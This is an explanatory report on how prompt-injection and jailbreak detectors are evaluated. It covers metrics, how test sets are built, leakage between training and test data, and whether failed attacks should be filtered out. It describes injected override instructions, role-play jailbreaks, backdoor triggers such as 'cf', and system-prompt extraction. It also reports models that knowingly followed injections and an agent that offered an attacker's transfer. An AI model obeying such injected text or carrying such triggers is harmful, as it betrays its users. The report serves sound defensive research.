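# Evaluating prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors: auROC, auPRC, balanced test sets and the filtering of failed attacks

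## What a detector outputs and how its errors are counted

A large language model receives text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. In a plain chatbot, the prompt is mostly what the user typed. In an email assistant or a shopping agent, it also contains messages, web pages and database records that other people wrote. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who controls part of the prompt can try to steer it. A prompt-attack detector is a separate program that screens prompts for such attempts. The model it protects is called the victim model. Prompts that contain an attack are called poisoned, and the rest are called clean or benign.

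OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it ranked first for the third year in a row, although it would have missed the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because security teams work hard to block injections.

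Detectors are a popular part of that work because they are easy to add. A team can install one without changing the model or the agent built around it (Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*). The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists detection as one defence among many, and warns that detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

### Four kinds of attack

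In a prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to the prompt that neither the developer nor the user wanted there, to make the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao et al., 2025), which proposes a single detector for several kinds of attack, takes ordinary film reviews, questions and text messages and adds a line telling the model to ignore what came before and print a letter of apology. Often the attacker is a third party who puts the instructions in a web page or an email for a model to read, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. The person harmed is then usually the user, since the model might forward private emails or summarise a document wrongly.

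A jailbreak tries to get a model to give an answer that its safety training would otherwise make it withhold. The attacker is usually the user. A typical jailbreak tells the model to play a character who never refuses, then asks the character for something the model would normally decline, such as an insulting poem about a named colleague.

Authors define "jailbreak" differently, so two "jailbreak detectors" may be built to detect rather different things. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a widely used detector, uses the word only for malicious instructions designed to override a model's safety features. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "jailbreak" and "unsafe" interchangeably, so a blunt request for something harmful counts even if it contains no trick.

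To plant a backdoor trigger, an attacker needs access to the model during training. Lin and colleagues took a public set of 52,000 training examples, inserted the letters "cf" into 5% of them, and replaced the answers to those with a polite refusal. A model they trained on this data answers normally unless "cf" appears somewhere in the prompt, in which case it refuses.

An adversarial change is a small edit that causes the model to make a mistake. One example in *UniGuardian* is a sentence that praises a film for handling its verbal jokes and slapstick well, which the victim model correctly labels positive. Adding the tag "#Disappointed" to the end flips the label to negative. The attacker wants this wrong label, but the edited text contains no instruction to produce it.

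Someone reading the prompt could spot the injected line about the apology letter, and probably the jailbreak too, but the letters "cf" look like a typo. They are an attack only because of how one model responds to them, so a detector that doesn't examine that model has very little evidence of the attack.

### What a detector reads

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) catalogues about forty-five "guardrails", a slightly broader term that also covers tools that block or rewrite text. It sorts them partly by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, while it is working, or after it has replied. For testing, the important difference is what information the detector gets.

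Meta's Prompt Guard takes only the prompt as input. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version as a classifier with two attack classes, direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Meta dropped the separate injection label in the second version because it found that objective too broad to be useful, leaving only "benign" and "malicious". A detector like this is text-based, so it gives a prompt the same score whichever victim model receives it.

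Llama Guard can also consider the model's answer. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to label either a user's message or a model's reply as safe or unsafe, using a written list of harms such as violence, illegal weapons and criminal planning. When Lin and colleagues tested later versions of it, they supplied both the prompt and the victim model's reply. Llama Guard is therefore a behaviour-based detector in their tests, since its label can depend on what the victim model wrote. The comparison is odd because the test can count a label as a miss even when it is correct by the criteria Meta trained Llama Guard on. For example, a letter of apology is not violent or criminal, so "safe" is correct by those criteria, but the test counts it as a miss. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors struggle when the attacker's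 goal falls outside their list of harms.

Other behaviour-based detectors use the model's internals. GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. Xie and colleagues pair a prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient for that pair. They first do this for two unsafe and two safe example prompts, and keep the slices of the model where the gradients of the two kinds differ most. A new prompt's score is the average similarity between its gradient and the stored unsafe gradient on those slices.

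UniGuardian scores a prompt by how much the model's predictions change when words in the prompt are masked. Lin and colleagues first have the model write its normal reply. They then make many copies of the prompt, each with a few randomly chosen words masked. With their default settings, a 100-word prompt gets 200 copies with about four masked words each. For each copy, they measure how much the masking shifts the model's next-word scores along the original reply. They standardise these shifts by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and the largest result is the prompt's "suspicion score".

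With the "cf" backdoor, most masked copies of the prompt still contain "cf", so the model is still likely to refuse. When masking removes "cf", a refusal becomes unlikely, so that copy stands out. No copy of a clean prompt should stand out as much, though Lin and colleagues concede that masking a word the task depends on can also have this effect.

UniGuardian needs the victim model's internal scores for each word, so anyone who receives only the model's finished text cannot run it. On one set of jailbreak prompts, with a victim model of 32 billion parameters, UniGuardian took about 4 seconds per prompt, while Prompt Guard took about a quarter of a second.

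### Scores, thresholds and yes-or-no answers

Most detectors output a score that is higher for more suspicious text. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a request that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. Llama Guard's score is the probability that the first word of its output is "unsafe".

To act on a detector's scores, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every prompt that scores above it. Detectors use very different scales, so a score of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing which detector produced it. Liu ran fifteen detectors at a default threshold of 0.5, while GradSafe's threshold is 0.25. UniGuardian's scores are not probabilities, and Lin and colleagues got its highest accuracy with thresholds that ranged from about 4 on a jailbreak set to about 7 on film reviews with adversarial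 tags.

They also suggest how a company can set the threshold. It can collect clean prompts that resemble its real ones, score them, and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of them score above it. With 1,000 clean prompts and a tolerance of 1%, ten would score above the threshold. The company should then check the threshold on new clean prompts, because a different share of them may score above it.

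Some detectors return only a hard output, a yes or no. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and Microsoft's Azure content-safety service gave them no continuous probability either. A hard output has a built-in threshold, so users can't make the detector stricter or more lenient, or tell which of two flagged prompts is more suspicious. Xie and colleagues therefore left both tools out of the comparison that needed scores. Other tests treat yes as 1 and no as 0 and put these values through the same formulas as scores, so the results apply to a single fixed decision rule.

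### Counting the errors

This table, called a confusion table, shows invented results for a detector with a fixed threshold on a test set of 100 poisoned and 100 clean prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean prompts | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of poisoned prompts that the detector flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean prompts that it flags (10 out of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are poisoned (80 out of 90, or about 89%). Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly (80 + 90 out of 200, or 85%).

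If we raise the threshold so that only 60 poisoned prompts and 2 clean ones score above it, the TPR drops to 60% and the FPR to 2%. Precision rises to 60 out of 62, about 97%, while accuracy falls to 79%. The detector and its scores are the same as before. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

Some detectors have high precision but low recall, and others have the reverse. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts labelled by human annotators, Xie and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 81.5% and a recall of only 14.5%. Most of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, but it missed most of the unsafe prompts. When they asked the language model Llama-2 whether each prompt was safe, it had a recall of 82.2% and a precision of 24.1%. On a second set, with 200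 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, Llama-2 caught 99% of the unsafe ones at a precision of 50.9%. It therefore also flagged roughly 190 of the 250 safe prompts, so its recall alone would make it look much better than it was.

A test set therefore needs clean prompts as well as poisoned ones. A program that flags everything has a perfect TPR, and some real detectors come close to doing this. Liu left two published detectors out of the main comparison because they flagged every harmless excerpt from software documentation, and a third flagged 99.9% of a mix of documentation, business emails and web pages. Another detector gave a score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated. An agent that discards flagged messages would have failed its user's task there, even though no attacker was involved. A test set with only clean prompts would be as useless as one with only poisoned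 prompts, because a program that never flags anything would pass it perfectly.

The share of poisoned prompts in a set is its prevalence, which is 50% in the table above. TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table, so adding more clean prompts of the same kind should barely change either. Precision and accuracy combine both rows, so they change with prevalence. The detector's 89% precision on this half-poisoned set therefore shouldn't be expected to hold at a different prevalence.

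Anyone publishing a result like this must first make two decisions. One is which prompts belong in the poisoned row. Meta wants Prompt Guard 2 to flag any attempted override, whether or not it is likely to work, so an injected line that the victim model ignores should still be caught. Lin and colleagues first try each poisoned prompt on the victim model and drop the ones that fail, a rule called the success filter in this report.

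The other decision is how to summarise the scores as one number. A confusion table describes one threshold, and a detector that outputs scores has a different table for nearly every possible threshold. Researchers can pick one threshold and defend the choice, but more often they summarise performance across all thresholds with auROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, or auPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Lin and colleagues report both.

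## How sets of poisoned and clean prompts are built

A detector can score well on a test set without recognising any attacks if the poisoned prompts differ from the clean ones in some other way, such as being longer or all coming from one website.

### UniGuardian's test sets

Lin and colleagues start from the test splits of six public datasets. Two of these, Prompt Injections (116 test prompts) and Jailbreak (262), already contain attacks and come with labels. The victim model receives their prompts unchanged.

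Three other collections contain no attacks: SST2 (1,821 snippets from film reviews), Open Question (660 questions) and SMS Spam (558 text messages). The researchers wrap each text in a task, such as asking the model what sentiment the text conveys. They then append the apology-letter instruction, always in the same words, to a random half of the prompts and leave the other half clean. Spam messages in that other half count as clean because nobody wrote them to steer a language model.

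The backdoor tests use the same three collections, but Lin and colleagues first train the victim models. They use two triggers, "cf" and the phrase "I watched 3D movies". For each trigger, they poison a separate copy of the training data at the same 5% rate and train two 8-billion-parameter models on it, one by adjusting all its parameters and one by training only a small add-on. They then insert the trigger into a random half of the test prompts. A harder version scatters two triggers, "cf" and "bb", through the prompt, and either one alone causes the refusal.

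Each adversarial prompt is a negative text with a cheerful tag such as "#Happy" added, or a positive text with a gloomy tag. The test set includes only the prompts where the tag changed the victim model's answer, along with an equal number of clean texts drawn at random from the original collection. The tags changed the answer less than 1% of the time on small models and on the Open Question and SMS Spam collections, so the test covers only the two largest models, with prompts from SST2 and from Emotion, a set of 612 short texts that express joy or sadness.

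UniGuardian scores all these prompts with its usual masking procedure. For masked copy i, the shift in the model's predictions is

S_i = (1/k) Σ_j (σ(L_ij) − σ(L_bj))²

Here k is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's normal reply. L_bj denotes the model's raw next-word scores at position j of that reply given the intact prompt, and L_ij denotes the same scores given copy i. The function σ maps each raw score to a value between 0 and 1. The suspicion score is the largest S_i after standardisation. For a 100-word prompt at the default settings, the chance that all 200 copies leave a given word unmasked is about 0.03%, so at least one copy will almost certainly mask a one-word trigger.

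Lin and colleagues report scores above 4,000 for some backdoored prompts, but the largest of n standardised values can't exceed roughly √n, which is about 14 for 200 copies. Their program probably standardises the values in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

### What a detector could pick up from these sets

In the three injection sets, a text search for "letter apologizing" would find every poisoned prompt and almost certainly no clean one. Its auROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every poisoned prompt outscores every clean one, would be 1. UniGuardian's auROC on these sets is between 0.78 and 0.90. The search would be useless against any other injection, but a detector trained on prompts like these could learn to rely on the same phrase and get a perfect score. SST2 supplies about 910 poisoned prompts, all with the same attack, so they show how a detector handles that attack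 in different reviews but very little about how it handles other attacks.

UniGuardian has no training stage, so it can't have memorised the apology line. The sets may still suit it, because most of the attacks depend on a few words and produce a reply nothing like the normal one. On the single-trigger backdoors its auROC is at least 0.94. Lin and colleagues also tested it on blunt malicious requests that a program had rewritten to be subtler, so that the attack no longer depends on any single word. UniGuardian's auROC on these was 0.67, compared with 0.81 for asking a language model whether to let the prompt through.

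Detectors that read the victim model's reply can also use it to tell poisoned prompts from clean ones. In the apology and backdoor tests, the success filter is supposed to keep only the poisoned prompts that made the model apologise, so searching the replies for "sorry" would separate the classes almost perfectly. The apologies can also mislead a detector. Granite Guardian, an IBM model that judges whether an exchange is harmful, had an auROC of 0.13 on film reviews with the "cf" backdoor, which means that clean prompts scored higher than poisoned ones in about 87% of pairs. It probably rates a polite refusal as even safer than an ordinary answer. Reversing its scores would make it a fairly good detector on this set, but no better at recognising backdoors.

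Poisoned prompts are also longer than clean ones. The review about verbal jokes and slapstick is ten words long, or about 25 with the task in front of it, and the injected instruction adds 17. This favours any detector whose scores rise with length. UniGuardian may be one, because it makes more masked copies of longer prompts, and the largest of many standardised values tends to be higher than the largest of a few. Adding 17 harmless words to each clean prompt would remove the difference in length.

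The injected line also makes up about 40% of that prompt, far more than it would in many real documents. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *LongPIBench* that most injection benchmarks use prompts of tens to a few hundred tokens, while real applications often process thousands or tens of thousands. A short injected instruction is a tiny part of a 10,000-token research paper.

All thirteen adversarial tags are hashtags or emoticons, which film reviews rarely contain. A detector could therefore do well on this test by flagging every text that contains one, but it would raise false alarms on a large share of social media posts. The poisoned class may also contain more ambiguous reviews than the randomly drawn clean class, because a tag probably flips a lukewarm review more easily than a glowing one. Using the untagged original of each successful case as its clean counterpart would have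 put the same reviews in both classes.

### Paired prompts and separate sources

Splitting one collection at random, as in the apology test, protects against differences in topic and source. Both halves contain film reviews by the same kinds of writers, so the poisoned and clean prompts differ on average only in what the researchers added.

That protection disappears when the poisoned and clean prompts come from different sources. Lin and colleagues also tested UniGuardian on human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, a collection of attacks. The clean prompts must have come from somewhere else, but the description of the test doesn't give their source. UniGuardian's auROC was 0.96 to 0.99 on this test, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 on the Jailbreak set. The attacks may have been easier to detect, or the clean prompts may have been easier to tell apart from them, and the result doesn't show which.

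A stricter design pairs every poisoned prompt with a clean version of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. A deployed browser agent encountered most of the injections on real websites. The pages in each pair share a topic, a layout and harmless instructions such as button labels and help text, so a detector can't use these to tell them apart. A detector trained on separately collected pages might learn such features instead of learning to recognise injections. When Chen and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as detectors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of the clean pages, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 21 to 28%.

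Pairing removes clues in the surrounding text but not clues in the injection itself. To protect privacy, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the pages but left the injections word for word, so the injections may differ in style from the text around them. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection is in a language that the rest of the page doesn't use. The set is also limited to injections that large language models can recognise, because three models voted twice on each candidate page and a page needed at least four of the six votes to stay in. This limit probably makes the test easier for similar models.

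Some attacks can't be paired in this way. Deleting the injected line from a film review leaves a normal review, but a jailbreak often has no clean original because the attacker wrote the whole prompt as an attack. Researchers then have to find clean prompts elsewhere and make them as similar to the jailbreaks as they can.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 991 poisoned and 2,707 clean examples of text that agents read on the web. The two classes come from different sources but are matched by type, so comments are compared with comments and image captions with image captions. They argue that, with this matching, a low false-positive rate shows that a detector has picked up patterns related to attacks. That seems too strong, because a detector can still separate the classes by features peculiar to their sources. Among emails and messages, for example, the 31 poisoned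 texts come from one published attack method, while the 173 clean ones come from two collections made for spam filtering.

### Holding out whole collections

Researchers usually train a detector on some of a collection's prompts and test it on others from the same collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates detectors' scores. The experiment used 18 collections totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input.

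In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher mixes all the prompts, trains a classifier on four fifths of them, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every prompt has been tested. A classifier attached to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an auROC of 0.996 with this method. Fomin then left one collection out of the training and tested on it, repeating this for each collection, and the auROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. Some of the drop may come from how the auROC was calculated. The 0.912 figure pools the scores of seventeen separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one needn't mean the same as 0.6 from another.

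The drop in accuracy varied widely between collections. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one general collection of injections and jailbreaks, and from 99.5% to 79.4% on a large set of attempts to extract a password. Another collection lost only 1.2 points. The collection behind UniGuardian's 116-prompt set lost 2.5 points, but its ordinary test accuracy, 80.2%, was the lowest of the six that Fomin compared in this way.

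One reason to expect a drop is that six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only clean prompts. A classifier can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which collection they came from. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's collection was right 96.6% of the time.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the average loss was still 12.5 points in five collections with a real mixture of clean and malicious prompts. Removing 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular collections changed the auROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving each collection equal weight in training, failed to close it.

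If the same prompt appears twice, a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. In one check, 10.5% of the data were exact copies shared between collections. All of them were clean, and many were stock phrases or email headers. Fomin expects removing them to widen the gap, because they make the ordinary test easier.

Holding out a collection is a strict test only if the remaining collections are different enough from it. Two of the 18 collections are lists of plainly harmful requests. Accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when they were held out of the training data separately, but 44.6% when both were held out together.

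### Clean prompts that look like attacks

A detector that flags the word "ignore" can look excellent on a test set full of film reviews, because they seldom contain that word. The same detector would also block a programmer who asks whether a warning is safe to ignore. To reveal such detectors, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 clean prompts.

The candidate words were those that rank much higher by frequency in collections of injections than in collections of ordinary prompts. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that didn't belong, which left 113. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of these words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked that the sentences were harmless.

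The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of these prompts. Two other open detectors flagged between 94% and 95%, and a popular one from ProtectAI flagged 43%. Li and Liu compare such results with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a detector that never flags anything would score 100% here. Llama Guard 3 flagged just one of the 339 prompts, but it caught an average of only 28% of the attacks across two sets of real injections.

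The paper also introduces a detector, InjecGuard, that classifies 87% of NotInject correctly. Li and Liu first trained a version that scored 64%, looked for single words that it wrongly flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around one, two or three of those words. They then retrained the detector with these sentences included. They made the sentences in much the same way as NotInject, which they didn't use for training, so some of the 23-point gain may come from training on similar sentences. On a separate set of difficult clean prompts, the same training improved accuracy by about 3 points, from 88% to 91%, although there was less room for improvement.

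Newer models do much better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flags none of the sentences with one or two attack-like words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite Guardian did worst of the models compared, flagging 1.8% of sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. These are general safety classifiers, however, and the Llama Guard 3 result shows that a model can raise few false alarms on NotInject and still miss many injections.

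### Building a test from an agent's own tools

In an agent, a detector mostly screens what the agent's tools return, such as emails, calendar entries and database records. Liu, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built test sets from such outputs. One source was AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. It includes a list of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls for 97 tasks without a language model and saved the 339 outputs. The simulated data contained no planted attacks, so all the outputs were clean and did not need to be labelled by hand.

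To build the poisoned class, Liu inserted an attack at every injection point in the benchmark, reran the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. An earlier, simpler method searched each output for the text of the attack. AgentDojo adds line breaks when it prints long text, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs clean. If a detector had caught them, they would have been counted as false positives.

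The main AgentDojo set uses three wordings of the attack and contains 432 injected and 585 clean outputs. The clean outputs are those that the attacks didn't change. The counts imply that these are 195 outputs repeated three times, once for each wording, and that the clean originals of the injected outputs aren't among them. Those originals seem harder to classify correctly. At its default threshold, PIGuard, the released form of InjecGuard, flags 100 of the 339 outputs from the clean run but only 39 of the 195, so it must flag 61 of the 144 originals, or 42%. Pairing every injected output with its clean original would probably have made PIGuard's results even worse.

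The second source was τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Liu added attacks to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write, and compared the 584 altered outputs with 1,533 clean ones, including the unaltered versions of those outputs. The third source was BIPIA, a benchmark that supplies ordinary emails, tables and answers about code, along with attacks to insert into them. It provided 1,200 clean and 2,435 injected texts.

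Liu then compared fifteen detectors. For seven of them, the table gives the share of injections each detector catches when its threshold is set so that it flags 1% of the clean texts in the same set. The last column gives the share of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs that each detector flags at its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
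| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

A team choosing by BIPIA would pick PIGuard, which ranks thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that keep their order between two benchmarks minus the share that swap. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so about 53 of the 105 pairs keep their order and 52 swap. It is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of the three differs significantly from zero, but with only fifteen detectors the last two could still reflect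 a moderate relationship.

False-positive rates were more predictable, as detectors' rankings on AgentDojo's clean outputs and on τ-bench's had a correlation of 0.67. But results on other kinds of clean text predicted these rates poorly. PIGuard's rate of 29.5% is more than twice InjecGuard's rate on NotInject, even though Liu found that the two detectors give identical scores.

PIGuard's public training data helps explain the gap between 95.1% and 2.1%. Liu searched it for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and clean texts. The data contains 1,116 full BIPIA examples, which include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails. It contains no attacks from the test half, which is the only half used for the 95.1%. But PIGuard was trained on similar attacks in the same kinds of text, and even in some of the same emails, while it was trained on none of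 AgentDojo's attack wordings. The search finds only exact copies, so the real overlap may be larger.

Training on an attack's wording seemed not to help PIGuard detect it on τ-bench, where the surrounding text was unfamiliar. The τ-bench attacks come from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but in short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't, though only nine attacks were new to it.

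Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, fits this explanation. Liu found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in its five training sources with injections aimed at agents, but those sources contain many instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

UniGuardian's first two test sets, Prompt Injections and Jailbreak, would give PIGuard a similar advantage, because Li and Liu list 546 prompts from the first collection and 1,044 from the second among its training data. Even if none of the test prompts were among them, a good result would partly reflect training on the same collections. For thirteen of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, the published information isn't enough to check for this kind of overlap.

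## Attempted and successful attacks as the positive class

A prompt can contain an attack that has no effect. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors that read a model's internal signals. In one of their test prompts, the model must summarise a support ticket that contains an instruction for any AI processing it to reveal its hidden system prompt. If the model writes an ordinary summary, or mentions the instruction and refuses to follow it, the attack has failed, although the prompt still contains it. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only when the model's reply visibly does what the attacker asked.

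Whether a prompt contains an attack depends mostly on who wrote it and why, but the same attack can steer one model and not another. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, and 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

A model can also recognise an attack and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study in which Dong and colleagues applied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to a small Qwen model. In 47% of the 634 turns where the model was exposed to an injection and a probe flagged it, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. Probes trained to detect exposure to an injection had an auROC of 0.959 to 0.976, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained to predict the attack's success, so exposure was apparently easier to detect than success was to predict.

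### The argument for dropping failed attacks

Lin and colleagues ask whether a trigger is "actively steering the model's behavior", and they describe UniGuardian as a detector of successfully activated attacks. They state the success filter in a few lines without defending it, but the argument behind it seems to be that a failed attack isn't steering the model, so UniGuardian should give it a low score. On this argument, a test that counted the low score as a miss would penalise a correct answer.

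The description of UniGuardian's purpose is accurate, since masking an injected line that the model ignores barely changes the reply. But Lin and colleagues describe the filter as applying to the whole comparison, and some of the other detectors have a different purpose. The current version of Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, is meant to catch failed attempts too. When such a detector flags a failed attack as intended, the filter removes that detection from its results.

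A failed attack may still be steering the model, because attacks are scored as succeeding or failing and some failures come close to success. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a general-purpose detector of AI misbehaviour called Jev, uses a benchmark where an injection succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's tool. In one case the agent didn't call the tool, but offered to make the attacker's $500 transfer if the user wanted it. The benchmark counts this attack as a failure, although a distracted user might well accept the offer.

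Failed attacks can also have measurable effects inside the model. Attention Tracker, one of the five detectors in Gupta and Tembey's comparison, measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. Its auROC on failed attacks was 0.69 with Qwen and 0.64 with Gemma. Both scores are well below its results on successful attacks, but above the roughly 0.5 expected if failed attacks affected attention no more than clean prompts did.

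Even if both claims about UniGuardian and failed attacks were true, they would support counting failed attacks as negatives rather than dropping them. If a low score is the right answer for a failed attack, the test should count a high score as a false alarm. When the test drops failed attacks, neither high nor low scores on them affect the detector's result. That fits better with the view that a failed attack has no clearly right answer.

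### The mixture identity

The effect of the filter on auROC follows from a short calculation. The auROC is the chance that a random poisoned prompt outscores a random clean one, with ties counting half. Let a be the attack success rate, and draw a poisoned prompt at random from all the attempts. With probability a it is a successful attack, and its chance of outscoring a clean prompt is the auROC on successes. With probability 1 − a it is a failed attack, and its chance is the auROC on failures. Adding the two cases gives

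auROC(all attempts) = a × auROC(successes) + (1 − a) × auROC(failures)

This holds exactly for any test set, provided that all three figures use the same clean prompts.

Suppose that 40% of attacks succeed, and consider two hypothetical detectors. The first is behaviour-based and has an auROC of 0.95 on successful attacks but 0.5 on failed ones, because it can't distinguish a failed attack from a clean prompt. Its auROC on all attempts is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. The second is text-based and has an auROC of 0.85 on successful attacks, failed attacks and all attempts. The text-based detector has the higher auROC on all attempts (0.85 against 0.68), but the behaviour-based detector has the higher auROC once failed attacks are filtered out (0.95 against 0.85).

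Both rankings are correct, because the text-based detector is better at finding attempts and the behaviour-based one is better at finding attacks that work. Without the filter, the ranking also depends on the success rate. With these numbers, the two detectors tie when about 78% of attacks succeed, and above that rate the behaviour-based one ranks higher with or without the filter.

Rearranging the identity shows how much the filter adds to a detector's score:

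auROC(successes) − auROC(all attempts) = (1 − a) × [auROC(successes) − auROC(failures)]

Filtering out failed attacks matters most when most attacks fail and the detector responds very differently to failed and successful attacks. If the detector separates failed attacks from clean prompts better than it separates successful ones, filtering lowers its score.

Statisticians know a special case of this. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied data in which some examples carry the wrong label. Let α be the share of the positive class that really belongs with the negatives, and β the share of the negative class that really belongs with the positives. They proved that

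auROC(corrupted) = (1 − α − β) × auROC(true) + (α + β)/2

Treating failed attacks as mislabeled clean prompts means setting α to 1 − a and β to 0. The measured auROC is then a × auROC(successes) + (1 − a)/2, which is the mixture identity with an auROC of 0.5 on failures. At a success rate of 40%, a true auROC of 0.95 falls to 0.68 and a true auROC of 0.85 falls to 0.64. Under this assumption the order of the detectors can't change, so researchers who only want a ranking don't need to filter out failed attacks.

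But the theorem assumes that the mislabelled examples look just like ordinary members of the other class. A failed injection still looks like an injection to a text-based detector, so the detector's auROC on failures is far from 0.5, which is why the two invented detectors can swap ranks.

### A measured example

Gupta and Tembey report auROC separately for successful and failed attacks, against the same 1,000 clean prompts. All five detectors read the victim model's internals. PIShield is a classifier trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones using the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt. J-Lens reads concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The exposure probe comes from Dong and colleagues. Role Confusion measures how much the injected text resembles a system instruction in the model's internal representation.

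| Detector | Qwen, all | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

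On Gemma, PIShield leads by a wide margin when all attempted attacks count as positives, but Attention Tracker leads when only successful attacks do. The exposure probe moves from last place to second. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker score almost the same on all attempts, at 0.793 and 0.794, but differ by 0.31 on successful attacks.

PIShield and J-Lens both look inside the model, but they do worse on successful attacks with both models, so the filter doesn't favour every detector of this kind. Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to the generation of the reply carry more information about whether an attack succeeds. The exposure probe fits this explanation less well, since it does better on successes even though its training labels recorded only exposure. Gupta and Tembey adapted all five methods to one prompt format, so the results apply to these adaptations and not to the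 detectors as first published.

The success rates partly reflect how hard the researchers worked on their attacks. Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with reworked versions that succeeded. Without these replacements, the success rate would have been about 37% instead of 40% on Qwen, and about 17% instead of 28% on Gemma. An auROC on all attempts therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the detector.

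### Where the filter came from

Researchers faced the same choice with adversarial images, pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) detected them in *Feature Squeezing* by simplifying each picture, for instance by reducing the number of colours, and comparing the classifier's predictions before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. They tested eleven attack methods on three image collections, and some of the altered pictures didn't fool the classifier.

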